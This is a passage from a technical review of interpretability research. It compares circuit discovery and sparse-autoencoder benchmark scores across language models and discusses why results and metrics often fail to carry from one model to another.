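Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, were specific to their task but inconsistent across examples. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its score by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons did, but the neurons that recurred across examples covered only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit. On Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of Gemma Scope latents were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

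Finding the same kinds of component in two models' IOI circuits is weak evidence that the models share an IOI mechanism. Even within one model, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) question whether a task has a single circuit. They wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested each circuit on the other variants. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was about as faithful to another variant as that variant's own circuit.

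Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The last seven are the best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, since one mechanism may contain the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not vice versa.

The totals mostly reflect one task, entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. In this task, the model has to recall which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

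A circuit with high faithfulness can still mix several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on a dataset that was half arithmetic and half entity binding. On Llama, the circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, although the circuit for each task alone scored below 0.2 on the other task. Together, the two single-task circuits contained 98% of the mixed-dataset circuit's edges, so the search had largely merged them.

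Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a single task and varied only how common the words were. When a sequence repeated in the prompt, the model had to copy the word that had followed it earlier. The researchers extracted 75 circuits using ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. They extracted three circuits for each model in each of five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a mixed control).

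Circuits from different bands shared fewer edges than circuits from the same band, but the gap was at most 0.032. This is weak evidence of specialisation because repeated searches within one band found circuits that differed by far more. Their average overlap was 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest.

The differences between bands also had almost no effect on what the circuits did. Edges found for only one band helped 81% to 97% as much on the other bands as on that one. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. To check that their tests could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished between them.

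### Whether these findings conflict

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery* and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied different things, so their findings conflict less than they first appear to. The first seems to show that one task can have several mechanisms, and the second that seemingly different mechanisms are the same. Adding a person to an IOI sentence changes what the model has to work out, while using a rarer word in a copying task does not. The results agree where the tasks are similar. Rai and colleagues also tested sequence copying, and all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions.

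Both studies also suggest that overlap is a poor guide to function. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, so overlap could not have predicted which of these two outcomes a pair would have. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had a lower median, 0.45.

Findings are in more serious tension over whether circuits are specific to tasks. Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit damages other tasks about equally, while Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one task usually can't perform another. Both can be true if tasks share components that each task needs but that aren't enough for any task on their own. Removing a shared MLP then harms both arithmetic and entity binding, but keeping only the arithmetic edges leaves out connections that entity binding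 needs.

The low consistency of neuron circuits may mean that different examples use different computations, or that the search selects arbitrarily among interchangeable neurons, as it did with edges in Pythia. Testing whether one example's neurons work for another example would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and Subramani did not run this test.

### One algorithm on six model families

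Researchers can at least rule out the choice of software as an explanation for differences between models by using the same library for all of them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present one such library, CircuitKIT, which is built on TransformerLens, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran the circuit-discovery method EAP-IG with the same settings on six models from different families, changing only the model's name in the code. One task was greater-than, where the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

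| Model | Patching: IOI | Patching: greater-than | Ablation: IOI | Ablation: greater-than | Stability: IOI | Stability: greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.919 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.978 | 0.542 | 0.805 | 0.896 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.654 | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.244 | 0.858 | 0.812 | 0.874 |
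| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.799 | 0.961 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 | 0.879 | 0.891 |

"Patching" and "ablation" are both faithfulness scores. Patching replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and ablation replaces them with zeros. "Stability" is the average overlap between circuits found in the same model from three different samples of prompts.

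EAP-IG appears to work almost perfectly on all six models when tested by patching, but when tested by ablation on the IOI task, it works on Phi-2 and mostly fails on Gemma. A low ablation score may reflect how badly a model handles the zeros used in ablation, which are unlike the values it normally computes with. It is therefore risky to interpret the spread in scores as a difference in how the models name the indirect object.

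The stability scores are high partly because circuits at this setting keep about 70% of a model's components, 371 out of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.54 (0.49 of the components in both, divided by 0.91 in either). The observed overlap of 0.80 to 0.92 is clearly above chance, but it doesn't show that the search keeps finding the same small mechanism. Large circuits also make high patching scores easier to reach. Gemma's IOI circuit did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of equal size, while Llama's did 7.2 times as well.

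Each of these scores describes a circuit within its own model. The scores show that one procedure runs on six model families and gives repeatable results, but two models can both score 1.000 with circuits that have nothing in common.

The choice of algorithm can cause larger differences than the choice of model. Seth and colleagues also ran six algorithms on GPT-2 small and compared each one's top 15 components with 15 heads from the known IOI circuit. EAP-IG found nine of them. CD-T, which splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts, found none and selected mostly MLPs, yet its circuit scored 0.894 on patching and 1.000 on ablation. Li and Subramani similarly found that circuits from EAP-IG and another attribution method, RelP, overlapped by only 0.23 on the same model and task. This was less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

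There is also no agreed best method for finding circuits. ACDC did badly in Seth and colleagues' test, with a patching score of 0.208. They attribute this to forcing its edges into a fixed number of components. But Bayat Makou and colleagues chose ACDC because, at matched circuit sizes, it kept 79% to 99% of accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, compared with 2% to 15% for EAP-IG. If one team uses ACDC on Pythia and another uses EAP-IG on Llama, their circuits will probably differ for reasons that have little to do with the models.

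### Code concepts in Qwen and DeepSeek

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Because a programming language has a fixed grammar, Wilam could list the concepts in advance (58 for Python and 57 for Rust) and measure each one the same way in both models.

A "circuit" here is a set of neurons, not a graph found by patching. For a concept such as the `for` loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contain a loop but otherwise vary, and put the neurons whose activation exceeded 0.5 in magnitude on every prompt into set A. Set B comes from prompts where the word "for" appears but doesn't start a loop, for example in a comment. The concept's score is the share of A that is not in B. If A has 200 neurons and 150 are also in B, the score is 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the neurons in A respond to the loop itself and not just to the word.

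Concept rankings in Qwen and DeepSeek were moderately similar, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. In both models, the share of neurons associated with Rust concepts was two to three times the share for Python concepts. But in Qwen, Python keywords such as `import` and `break` scored far higher on average than control structures with a body, such as loops (0.314 against 0.090), while in DeepSeek the two groups scored almost the same.

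For both programming languages, the neurons most specific to a concept were around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Qwen has 28 layers and DeepSeek has 32, so these neurons were roughly two thirds of the way through Qwen and one fifth of the way through DeepSeek. The mismatch is therefore larger in relative depth than in layer numbers.

The circuits also grew differently from layer to layer. For six simple Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of active neurons at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none before layer 10.

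Some of this may come from the fixed threshold of 0.5, which can be too strict for a model with small activations and too loose for one with large activations. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every neuron passed it. The agreement in ranking is probably more reliable than the depth results, because a rank correlation ignores overall differences in scale. Two models are also too few to tell whether the training data, the architecture or the random starting point changed where the circuits are.

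### Three models with a billion active parameters

Xu compared the attention heads behind four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture of experts that uses about a billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Every word in the prompts was a single token in all three tokenizers, so differences in how the tokenizers split words can't explain differences between the models. For each model, Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, removed them by fixing their output at its average, and recorded the change in accuracy. For most sets of heads, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers, repeating this ten times.

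Besides IOI and greater-than, the tasks were continuing a sequence such as the days of the week and recalling which of two people lives in which city. The table shows the type of head whose removal changed accuracy most, and the change in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token (−82) | S-inhibition (−32) | Name-mover (−18) |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the first year (−69) | None; the same type only narrows the margin | Previous-token (−6) |
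| Sequences | Heads chosen for attending to the current item (−38) | Same type, all in the first layer (−81) | Previous-token (−58) |
| Cities | Mainly induction heads (−16) | Previous-token (−32) | Previous-token (−38) |

All three models can do IOI, ranking the indirect object above the subject on almost every prompt, but a different type of head matters most in each. In Pythia, removing the heads that look like name movers raised accuracy by 7 points. According to Xu, these heads attend to a name that earlier layers have already selected. A head can therefore have the right attention pattern without the expected causal role, so comparing roles between models requires interventions as well as attention scores.

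Xu says that no two of the twelve cells have the same main type of head with a similar effect. The cities task seems to conflict with this, since previous-token heads ranked first in both OLMo and OLMoE and had similar effects. The rankings within a model are also imperfect. For greater-than in OLMoE, the previous-token set had eight heads and the task-specific set only five, so a one-point difference between them could come from set size. For sequences in OLMo, removing random heads from the same layer caused an average loss of 58 points, so most of the 81-point loss from removing the chosen heads was not specific to them.

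A circuit's effect may not show up in accuracy. Removing S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left its first choice on IOI almost unchanged, but the average logit difference between the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95, so the heads affect how strongly the model prefers the right name. From accuracy alone, these heads would have seemed to matter in OLMo but not in OLMoE.

Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small also looks odd. The model gave the right name only 13% of the time, although other researchers treat it as the standard model for this task. The prompts may explain the difference, but the difference is a reason to be careful about combining Xu's results with theirs.

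### GPT-2 and Pythia at the same size

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are convenient to compare because both have 12 layers of 12 heads and 768-dimensional activations. Zhang and colleagues ran twelve tasks on each with a method that ranks heads without corrupted prompts. It computes gradients for five paraphrases of each prompt, finds the directions the gradients share, and scores each head by how much it contributes to them. On GPT-2 small, the top ten heads for IOI were all in the known 26-head circuit. The team reports that the method ranks heads about as well as the EAP methods or better on both models.

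The method works on both GPT-2 and Pythia, but the two models may still use different circuits. A ranking method can be equally accurate on two models that solve a task with entirely different heads.

In the team's analysis of GPT-2 small, heads in the first three layers served all twelve tasks, and the heads specific to one task or a few related ones were in the last five layers. Researchers could check for this layout in other models without matching individual heads.

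### What is computed, where, and by which parts

Wilam divides the question of universality into what gets a circuit, where the circuit is, and how it builds up over the layers. Together with Xu's results, this suggests asking separately what a model computes, where it computes it, and which parts perform the computation.

Different models are somewhat similar in what they compute. Qwen and DeepSeek have dedicated neurons for broadly the same code concepts, and all three of Xu's models could solve the same tasks. There is less evidence that models use the same algorithms. On ordinary IOI sentences, one model might find "Mary" by suppressing the repeated name and another by copying the name that occurs once. Both would give the same answer, so whether they perform the same computation depends on how finely we describe it.

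A finding's location in one model is a poor guide to its location in another. Matching relative depth can miss by almost half the depth of a model, as the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek shows, even though it looked like a sensible correction in the refusal example. A team moving a finding to a new model should search all the layers again.

The circuit components also differ, at least between model families, though they may be more alike within a family. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, an earlier study of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters found that the algorithm for IOI stayed stable across model sizes and through training, while the individual heads changed. In Xu's three models, which had different developers, data or architectures, even the type of head differed.

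Transfer tests could make comparisons of algorithms more rigorous by showing which variants of a task share a circuit in each model. Researchers can't run a Pythia circuit inside OLMo, but they can compare these patterns of sharing across models. Rai and colleagues' counts already allow a rough comparison. For sequence copying, circuits transferred both ways between every pair of variants in all three models. For entity binding, they transferred both ways for 19 of 51 pairs in Llama and 9 of 50 in Qwen, so Llama seems to reuse one mechanism for more kinds of question.

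In the fourth premise, "the same circuit" therefore needs a qualification. Two teams might reasonably report that both their models have a circuit that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. To claim that the circuits work the same way, they would need matching effects from the same interventions, found with the same algorithm, and a difference between models that exceeds the variation within each one.

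### From small models to large ones

Most of these circuits come from models with up to 4 billion parameters, and none come from models with more than 8 billion. Many of the models people use are far larger.

Finding a stable set of edges will probably be harder in those models. Rai and colleagues put the number of edges at about 10,000 for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama-3.1-8B. Circuits from repeated searches overlapped less in the larger Pythia models, although the number of edges may matter as much as the number of parameters. Pythia-1b has more parameters than Pythia-410m but fewer edges, and its circuits overlapped slightly more. Computing time is another obstacle, since extracting the circuits in five small Pythia models took about 736 GPU hours.

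Larger models may also have more redundancy. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, earlier work on Llama-2 7B found several parallel pathways that each produce the answer during step-by-step reasoning. If a model has a backup for every important head, removing one head has little effect, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the head plays no part. OLMo's greater-than result, where accuracy held up while the margin shrank, may be a mild case of this redundancy.

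The warnings about method are the findings most likely to hold for models of any size. Circuit overlap is a poor measure of function in small models, and the choice of algorithm changes which circuit researchers find. They have no reason to trust overlap or any one algorithm's circuit more in large models. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in Rai and colleagues' study showed the same mixture of transfer and failure as GPT-2.

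Particular circuits are a much weaker guide. Xu cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, in which the heads for a task differed from those in smaller models. If the main type of head for IOI differs among three models with a billion active parameters each, a team can't assume that a much larger model uses the same type as any of them. Large models may become more alike in their mechanisms, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts for their representations, but testing that would require running the same circuit study on several large models from different developers.

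Researchers also can't use small models to study how a large model does something the small models can't do. A small model can produce the one-word answers to IOI and greater-than in a single step. Planning a long piece of code or recognising a safety test has no such short answer, and a billion-parameter model may have no circuit for these tasks that researchers could compare with a larger model's.

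## Benchmarks of interpretability methods and whether their scores carry across models

The fifth premise was that scores mean the same in each model. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which fix a set of tasks and a way of scoring them. Researchers built the main interpretability benchmarks to rank several methods on one model, which holds the model constant. They can also use a benchmark to compare several models with one method, but differences in scores are then harder to explain. They may come from the models' internals, but also from how well each model does the task, how researchers built its dictionary, or chance.

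### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, score dictionaries with eight metrics:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to pick out new texts that activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well a simple classifier detects a concept, such as French text, from one, two or five latents |
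| Feature absorption | How often a general latent stays silent because a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while Parisians still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue |
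| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

SCR shows how such a score works. Suppose a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses, but its training examples contain only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. On a balanced test set it is right 65% of the time, while a classifier trained on balanced examples reaches 95%. Researchers then remove the 20 latents most closely tied to gender, and the first classifier's accuracy rises to 80%. The score is the share of the gap that this closes:

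SCR = (0.80 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.65) = 0.5

In a weaker model, the three accuracies might be 60%, 70% and 80%, which also gives 0.5. Dividing by the gap between the biased and balanced classifiers' accuracies is meant to make such cases comparable, but it makes the score sensitive to noise when the gap is small. If the biased classifier reached 60% and the balanced one 66%, one percentage point of noise would move the score by 0.17.

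Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 dictionaries of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual L0 values, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. Choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error would therefore have missed the type that separated concepts best.

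### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

SAEBench covers only sparse autoencoders. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also covers other methods. It has one leaderboard for finding circuits and one for finding variables, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Both leaderboards use the IOI task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC test. The variable leaderboard also uses RAVEL. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

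Because the faithfulness of a circuit depends on its size, Mueller and colleagues base their two circuit metrics on faithfulness measured at many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1.

Suppose circuits with 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of a model's edges have a faithfulness of 0, 1, 1.4 and 1. Multiplying the width of each interval by its average height gives

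CPR = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.06

CMD = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26

The half-size circuit gives the right answer a larger lead than the full model does, because it leaves out parts that work against that answer. This raises CPR, where higher is better, but also CMD, where 0 is best. CPR suits researchers who want to know what helps a model do a task, while CMD suits those who want to explain all of the model's behavior on that task.

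On average, EAP-IG found the best circuits by both measures. For variables, the best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labels for the variable to learn directions. Latents from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope did no better than the plain dimensions of the activation vector. Mueller and colleagues note that this agrees with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering models, in which sparse autoencoders did poorly against simple baselines.

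Both leaderboards accept new methods and test them on private examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on these leaderboards. Three teams entered eight methods for circuits, and one team entered two for variables. A method that discards edges with unstable effects did especially well on CMD, and one that averages several existing methods did best on CPR, so the organisers declared no clear winner. Since its publication, SAEBench has added sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

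### Whether the ranking of methods holds

The table gives CMD scores on IOI, the only task that MIB's circuit leaderboard covers for all four models. Lower scores are better. IPE, from the competition, scores whole paths through the model instead of single edges, and information flow routes select edges without intervention.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
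| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| IPE | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On GPT-2, four of the methods score within 0.01 of each other. On Qwen, their scores range from 0.02 to 0.57, and the two that were narrowly ahead on GPT-2 are far behind. Exact patching may have done worse because Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples. Information flow routes beat random circuits on GPT-2 but did worse than random on Gemma and Llama. Many teams have tested their methods only on GPT-2, which would have taught them little about how those methods perform on other models.

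Large differences between methods carry over across models better than small ones. On both Gemma and Llama, DAS had a higher average score than dictionary latents on every task in the variable track except addition.

SAEBench found similar differences between dictionary types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M when it compared them by reconstruction, but not when it compared them by labelled concepts. Matryoshka dictionaries had an advantage on spurious correlation removal (SCR) on Gemma but not on Pythia. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for these metrics to work. The discrepancy may also be partly due to the metric itself.

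Chanin (2026) audited six SAEBench metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and tested three of them (sparse probing, SCR and TPP) on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. At the standard setting, TPP did not correlate with how well a dictionary matched the true features. When computed with 500 latents removed, both scores also fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Chanin advises against using either metric. Sparse probing tracked the true features reasonably well, and sae-probes was the most reliable metric overall.

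### The same metrics on three models

Chanin also ran the metrics on public dictionaries for three models, each dictionary taken from about halfway through its model. A researcher comparing models with SAEBench would do something similar. Each score is the average of five runs on the same dictionary with different random seeds, and the probing scores use a single latent.

| Metric | Gemma-2-2B, 65k | Gemma-2-2B, 16k | GPT-2 small, 32k | Llama-3.1-8B, 32k |
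|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.700 | 0.782 |
| sae-probes, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.690 | 0.742 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.860 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.128 | 0.121 |

Llama ranks first on sparse probing when the test uses five datasets but falls behind Gemma when it uses 113. GPT-2, by far the weakest of the three models, has the latents that are easiest to describe. On SCR, the two Gemma dictionaries differ by 0.113, although both are for the same layer of the same model. This difference is more than twice the gap between the wider Gemma dictionary and the Llama one. A researcher with only one dictionary per model could easily mistake the effect of the dictionary's width for a property of the model.

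RAVEL is missing from the table because SAEBench's version hard-codes its entities and prompts for Gemma-2-2B. That version also stopped working after Hugging Face changed the format of a layer's output, though this time Python reported an error.

The repeated runs show how large a difference chance could produce. If single runs of a metric have standard deviation s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin multiplies s√2 by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. Two single runs must therefore differ by about 3.93s before the difference is unlikely to be chance. On the larger Gemma dictionary, this threshold is 0.004 for sae-probes with one latent and 0.031 for SCR with 10 latents removed. For TPP with 50 latents removed, it is 0.083, almost as large as the score of 0.094.

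### Whether a score measures the model at all

A score could be repeatable and still reflect mostly the text or the scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues raised this possibility when they found that latents from randomized Pythia models got description scores similar to those from trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never produced the same vector twice, and the scores fell to near chance. Good descriptions therefore need input with consistent structure, but often don't need a trained network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only pass on sparse structure that is already in the text or add some of their own.

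Researchers who use a randomized model as a baseline also need to say how they randomized it, because the method affects how closely the baseline resembles the trained model. Copies with new random weights that kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix resembled the trained model more closely than the model's actual starting weights did.

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own comparison, on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after training. Dictionaries for the trained model scored much higher on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. On TPP, the untrained model scored higher. They don't consider this a fault in the metric, because TPP measures a change in classifier accuracy and the untrained model's classifiers start with lower accuracy. They say they designed the metrics to compare dictionaries for the same model. The reply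 supports using SAEBench to rank methods but weakens the case for using it to compare models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the dictionary instead of the model. They trained three kinds of baseline dictionary on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B: one with decoder directions fixed at random values, one with encoder directions fixed at random values, and one whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. These baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing with RAVEL.

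The random baselines are partly trained, since training still adjusts everything that isn't frozen. In the version with restricted movement, each decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. Chanin tested a harsher control on Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary with random weights and a threshold adjusted to give the usual L0. It scored 0.744 on sparse probing, compared with 0.858 for the trained dictionary, and 0.291 on RAVEL, compared with 0.697. The metrics separate a trained dictionary from one that learned nothing, but the lowest possible score on sparse probing is well above zero.

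Chanin's other control shuffled the decoder directions, pairing each latent with another latent's direction. Sparse probing and automated interpretability gave almost exactly the same scores as before, because both measure only when a latent is active, not what it contributes to the model's activations. Showing that two models have equally good refusal latents would also require an intervention.

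High scores on interventions can also mislead if the method is too flexible. In the 2025 competition, new nonlinear versions of DAS raised the average score for finding a city's continent in Llama from 75 to 83 or 84. Arad and colleagues warn that highly flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain.

### Depth, dictionary family and the latents that matter most

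*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the simplest latents across models, those that respond to one word and its variants. There is little doubt about what these latents stand for. The study examined 3.9 million latents for six models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters.

When single-word latents were identified by when they were active, they were 46 times as common in the dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B as in the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of that gap probably comes from Llama Scope's conversion from TopK to JumpReLU, which changed the activation values used in the search, rather than from a difference between the models. When Cho and colleagues instead searched for decoder directions that pointed towards a word's embedding, they found 2,872 such latents in Llama Scope, and every one was active on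 its word at least once in the test text.

They then removed single-word latents, and the model's logit for the corresponding word fell significantly in 178 of the 208 combinations of dictionary set and layer. The cause of the drop could differ with depth. Removing a latent in an early layer disrupted the layers after it, while removing one in a late layer changed the output directly.

The dictionary family mattered more than model size. After researchers removed a Llama Scope latent, the associated word returned to within twice its former rank among the model's predictions 96% to 98% of the time, so other parts of the model or dictionary made up for the loss. Gemma Scope latents were harder to replace. According to Cho and colleagues, the difference between families also appears on the same base model, and changing only the activation rule reverses it, so the rest of the training recipe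 is the most likely cause. The dictionary family can presumably also change results for latents that represent refusal, not just those that represent words like "dog".

Benchmark averages also hide differences in how much each latent contributes to the total activation, because they usually count every latent equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each latent's dominance, its average share of the total activation. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation, and over 30% in some.

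Zhang and Wang also changed how descriptions are tested. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample of test texts may contain no example of it, and a judge that always answers "inactive" would then give any description a perfect score. They instead showed the judge three texts on which the latent was weakly, moderately and strongly active, and asked it to put them in order. Random guessing gives the right order one time in six. The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates.

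The 2.3-point gap is small, but it varied with the type of dictionary. The dominant latents were 5.1 points worse in TopK dictionaries and 1.1 points better in JumpReLU ones, though the JumpReLU difference was not significant. A TopK dictionary from Qwen-Scope and a JumpReLU dictionary from Gemma Scope 2 could therefore have the same average score even if the latents that contribute most are harder to interpret in one of them.

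### Conditions for comparing scores across models

Comparing scores across two models requires that both can do the task. GPT-2 answers 6% of MIB's questions about colours correctly, while Gemma and Qwen answer all of them, so a circuit for this task in GPT-2 would explain very little. Even when both models can do the task, their scores may not be comparable if they tokenize the input differently. Gemma gets 65% of the two-digit additions right and Llama 96%, but Llama also reads a number such as 42 as one token, while Gemma reads each digit separately. In its best layer, DAS scored 65 for the carried one in Llama and 35 in Gemma, which is chance level. Mueller and colleagues think the tokenizers are the likely reason, so the lower score doesn't show that Gemma adds without carrying.

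Researchers should also match depth and sparsity across models, or report scores for several values of each. In the first Gemma Scope, unlearning scores were close to zero about three quarters of the way through both the 2B and the 9B model, at every dictionary width. Descriptions of latents were often better at a low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores were better at values above 400. Comparing one model at an L0 of 50 with another at 150 would therefore give one of them an advantage, and which one would depend on the metric.

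Each model needs its own random baseline, and a ceiling is useful too. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, a classifier that read the whole activation was right 94% of the time on trained Pythia-1B and 84% on the random version, so most of what the tasks required was available without any training. Suppose a sparse-probing test for refusal gives 0.86 in model A and 0.80 in model B. Dictionaries trained on randomized copies of the models score 0.74 and 0.62, and classifiers that read the whole activation score 0.94 and 0.84. The share of the possible improvement that each dictionary achieves is then

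A: (0.86 − 0.74) / (0.94 − 0.74) = 0.60

B: (0.80 − 0.62) / (0.84 − 0.62) = 0.82

Model A has the higher raw score, but B's dictionary captures more of what training added.

Judging whether such a difference is real requires knowing the spread across seeds. If repeated runs of the test have a standard deviation of 0.005, two single runs must differ by about 0.02, or roughly 0.1 after rescaling, and more once the noise in the baselines is counted. The gap of 0.22 would probably still exceed that threshold. But those runs all use the same dictionary, and retraining it adds variation. When Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka dictionary with three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly beyond chance. On several others, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed. A comparison of two models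 should therefore include several dictionary training runs for each model, with the random baselines trained in the same way.

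## Applying findings from open models to closed ones

The sixth premise was that researchers study the same models they make claims about. Nearly all the findings so far come from open-weight models, while many people want to know about closed ones such as Claude and GPT. A refusal latent in Llama is evidence about GPT only if the two models refuse in a similar way, and researchers usually assume this similarity without measuring it. Chlenski and colleagues, a team at Meta, measured part of this similarity using log-probabilities, which some developers return through their APIs (interfaces that let customers' programs send text to a closed model).

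### What two log-probabilities reveal

Suppose a model has to answer "true" or "false". Just before answering, it has a final, normalised vector z. Each token t in its vocabulary has a learned vector u_t, and the token's logit is the dot product z·u_t. The model turns the logits into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(z·u_t) / Σₛ exp(z·u_s)

Taking logarithms gives

log P(t) = z·u_t − C, where C = log Σₛ exp(z·u_s)

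C depends on every token in the vocabulary. An API that returns only the few likeliest tokens doesn't give users enough to calculate it, so they can't recover any single logit. But C is the same for every token and cancels when they subtract one log-probability from another:

log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(u_true − u_false) = z·v

This difference, called the log-odds ℓ, is the projection of the internal state z onto the direction v, multiplied by v's length. If the API gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1. The user learns this one number about z, a vector with thousands of entries, without seeing z or v.

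Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine spellings of each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE". When the probability is split among several spellings, the log-odds are only approximately a projection.

Users can also intervene on the prompt. Deleting a sentence changes z to z′, and the resulting change in log-odds is the sentence's attribution:

Δℓ = (z − z′)·v = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v)

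If the deletion moves both probabilities to 0.4, the log-odds fall from 1.1 to 0, so the sentence's attribution is 1.1. The last expression separates how far the internal state moved from whether it moved along v. A deletion can move z a long way without affecting the answer if the movement is perpendicular to v.

### Three levels of fidelity

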